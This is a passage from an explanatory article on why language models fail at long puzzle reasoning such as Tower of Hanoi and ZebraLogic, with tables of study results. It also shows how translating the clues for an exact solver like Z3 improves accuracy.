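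Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, continuing from the resulting position, to keep each answer short. The model still began to fail at about 8 discs, and it wrote less per request once the puzzles became too hard. Two copies of the model working together did worse. They mostly avoided illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

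The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, a solution of up to 200 moves. With four seats, a simple routine works for any number of pairs: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and nobody is separated from their agent. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs, but they used a three-seat boat, which has no such easy routine. A puzzle can therefore become much larger without becoming harder if the extra moves only repeat the same routine.

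Both studies used models from 2025, and their puzzles require planning moves rather than deducing facts from clues. The studies are still relevant because a long deduction also requires the solver to accurately track a changing state.

### Telling slips from a missing method

The pattern of a model's errors can help to separate the possible causes:

| Test | Random slips | Too little room for text | Missing method |
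|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same puzzle | Different attempts fail | Long attempts fail | Nearly every attempt fails |
| Find the first error | Equally likely at any step | Often none before the text breaks off | At the first step that needs the method |
| Allow more text | Little change | Large improvement | Little change |
| Take a majority vote | Repairs most failures | Helps only if enough attempts finish | Repairs almost none |
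| Correct the first error and let the model continue | Usually finishes correctly | Still runs out | Fails again at a similar step |

Claude's error rate per move in the Hanoi puzzles must have risen with the number of discs. Claude was nearly perfect with 5 discs, which take 31 moves. If that means 95 per cent of attempts succeeded, and all the failures came from independent slips, the error rate was about 0.17 per cent per move. At that rate, Claude should have solved about 66 per cent of puzzles with 8 discs, and its first errors should have been spread fairly evenly over the 255 moves. But almost none of its 8-disc solutions were right. With 12 discs it failed before move 50, earlier than it did with 10.

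A missing rule for choosing moves doesn't explain this well either, since Claude made so many correct ones. It may have lost track of where the discs were, or stopped working through the moves and continued from memory. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes such a breakdown in Qwen3-4B, a small model. With 7 discs, which need 127 moves, it wrote 22 correct moves and then placed disc 5 on top of disc 3. It continued with illegal moves and wrote at move 63 that it had finished. Six discs need 63 moves, so the model may have been reproducing the outline of that smaller solution, though this is only a guess from a single case.

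Meyerson and colleagues' system completed a 20-disc puzzle by voting on one move at a time. This suggests that the error rate can stay low on a large puzzle when each request is small and the model doesn't have to reconstruct the position from a long list of moves.

ZebraLogic offers a closer test for logic puzzles, because Lin and colleagues sampled 128 answers from GPT-4o for every puzzle. The table gives the percentage solved:

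| GPT-4o | Small | Medium | Large | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Vote over 32 attempts | 84.1 | 34.3 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| At least one of 128 attempts right | 99.7 | 92.9 | 49.0 | 7.0 |

GPT-4o got nearly every medium puzzle right at least once, which blind guessing can't explain. Even the smallest medium puzzle has 1,296 arrangements, so 128 random guesses would find the right one only 9 per cent of the time. Rare slips in a sound procedure can't explain the model's failures, because voting would then have repaired most of them. The vote chose the answer whose cells agreed best with the other answers, and going from 32 to 128 votes didn't help at all.

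A mixture of deduction and guessing would produce this pattern. A model that correctly narrowed a puzzle down to 50 arrangements, but could deduce no further and picked one at random, would succeed at least once in 128 attempts 92 per cent of the time, yet it would fail 98 per cent of single attempts. Asking GPT-4o to look for mistakes in its own answer barely helped. Its overall score rose from 31.7 to 33.0 per cent, then fell to 32.1 when the researchers asked again.

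Conflict counts could help identify the missing part. A model that can't retract an assumption should solve puzzles without conflicts even when the grid is large, and fail puzzles with many conflicts even when the grid is fairly small. If a model's only weakness is occasional mistakes on individual steps, its failure rate should depend mainly on the number of steps. The reasoning model o1-preview wrote about 400 hidden tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, as expected if it was searching. Beyond about 30 conflicts, the amount of text stopped growing even though the puzzles needed more search, much as in the Apple experiments.

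Researchers could find the first error automatically with the solver check that Ali and colleagues developed for training. It tests whether each formal step contradicts the clues or earlier steps. It also tests whether the final answer is compatible with the steps, which would catch a model that deduced correctly and then wrote down a different answer.

### Giving the clues to an exact solver

A language model can avoid long deductions by translating the clues into a formal language and having a conventional solver do the deduction. Skaisgiris and colleagues built such a system around the exact cover problem. The solver receives a list of options, each covering certain items, and must choose options that together cover every item exactly once.

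In the three-house puzzle with Eric, Peter and Arnold, the clue "the Camry owner lives directly to the left of the Ford owner" becomes two options: Camry in house 1 and Ford in house 2, or Camry in house 2 and Ford in house 3. "Eric owns the Camry" becomes three options, one for each house. The solver must pick one option per clue without putting anything in two places, and fill every cell. These two clues allow Eric to be in house 1 or house 2, and the other clues rule out house 2.

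The model doesn't write these options itself. It calls a ready-made function for each clue, such as "directly left of", and supplies the names. A well-made puzzle has exactly one solution, so the system can catch some mistakes. If the solver finds no solution or more than one, the software tells the model to revise its translation. These are the results with this feedback, in per cent, under the same 4,096-token limit:

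| Model translating for the solver | Small | Medium | Large | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 98.4 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 88.5 |
| Magistral Small | 94.4 | 93.2 | 84.0 | 76.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 98.6 | 92.5 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 87.5 | 36.8 | 5.5 | 0.0 |

For Devstral, size hardly matters any more. Its deductions are guaranteed, but only for the puzzle that the model has written down.

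Devstral failed on 21 of the 1,000 puzzles, and 18 of those failures occurred in translation. The model gave no reasoning and called no functions in six cases, invented something or left out a necessary call in ten, and faced an ambiguous clue in two. One puzzle had "cat" in two categories, pets and animals, and a clue about "the person who has a cat". The model chose the wrong category, which made the clues contradict each other. The other three failures occurred when the software converted a correct solution back into the puzzle's words.

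A larger puzzle is also harder to translate, since it has more clues to get right. Skaisgiris and colleagues made 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses, ten attributes and about 10⁴⁶ possible arrangements. With the solver, Devstral's score fell to 60 per cent on these puzzles, while gpt-oss-20b scored highest, at about 85 per cent. Without a solver, none of the models they report on solved more than 1.25 per cent, and gpt-oss-20b reached the limit of 30,720 tokens every time before giving a solution.

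The choice of formal language also matters. Ali and colleagues cite a comparison of three solvers in which the quality of a model's translations varied considerably by solver, and accuracy depended strongly on translation quality.

A model that translates puzzles for a solver can depend on familiar wording. Flamant and colleagues connected two copies of Qwen3-0.6B through their hidden states, with one copy writing the answer and the other passing constraints to the solver Z3. After training that included clues in ZebraLogic's style, the pair solved 64.7 per cent of ZebraLogic on average, compared with 37.5 per cent for one copy alone. A pair trained without that style solved 81.1 per cent of new puzzles worded like its training data, but only 10.3 per cent of ZebraLogic. Z3 was the same in both cases, and Flamant and colleagues attribute the difference to memorized clue patterns.
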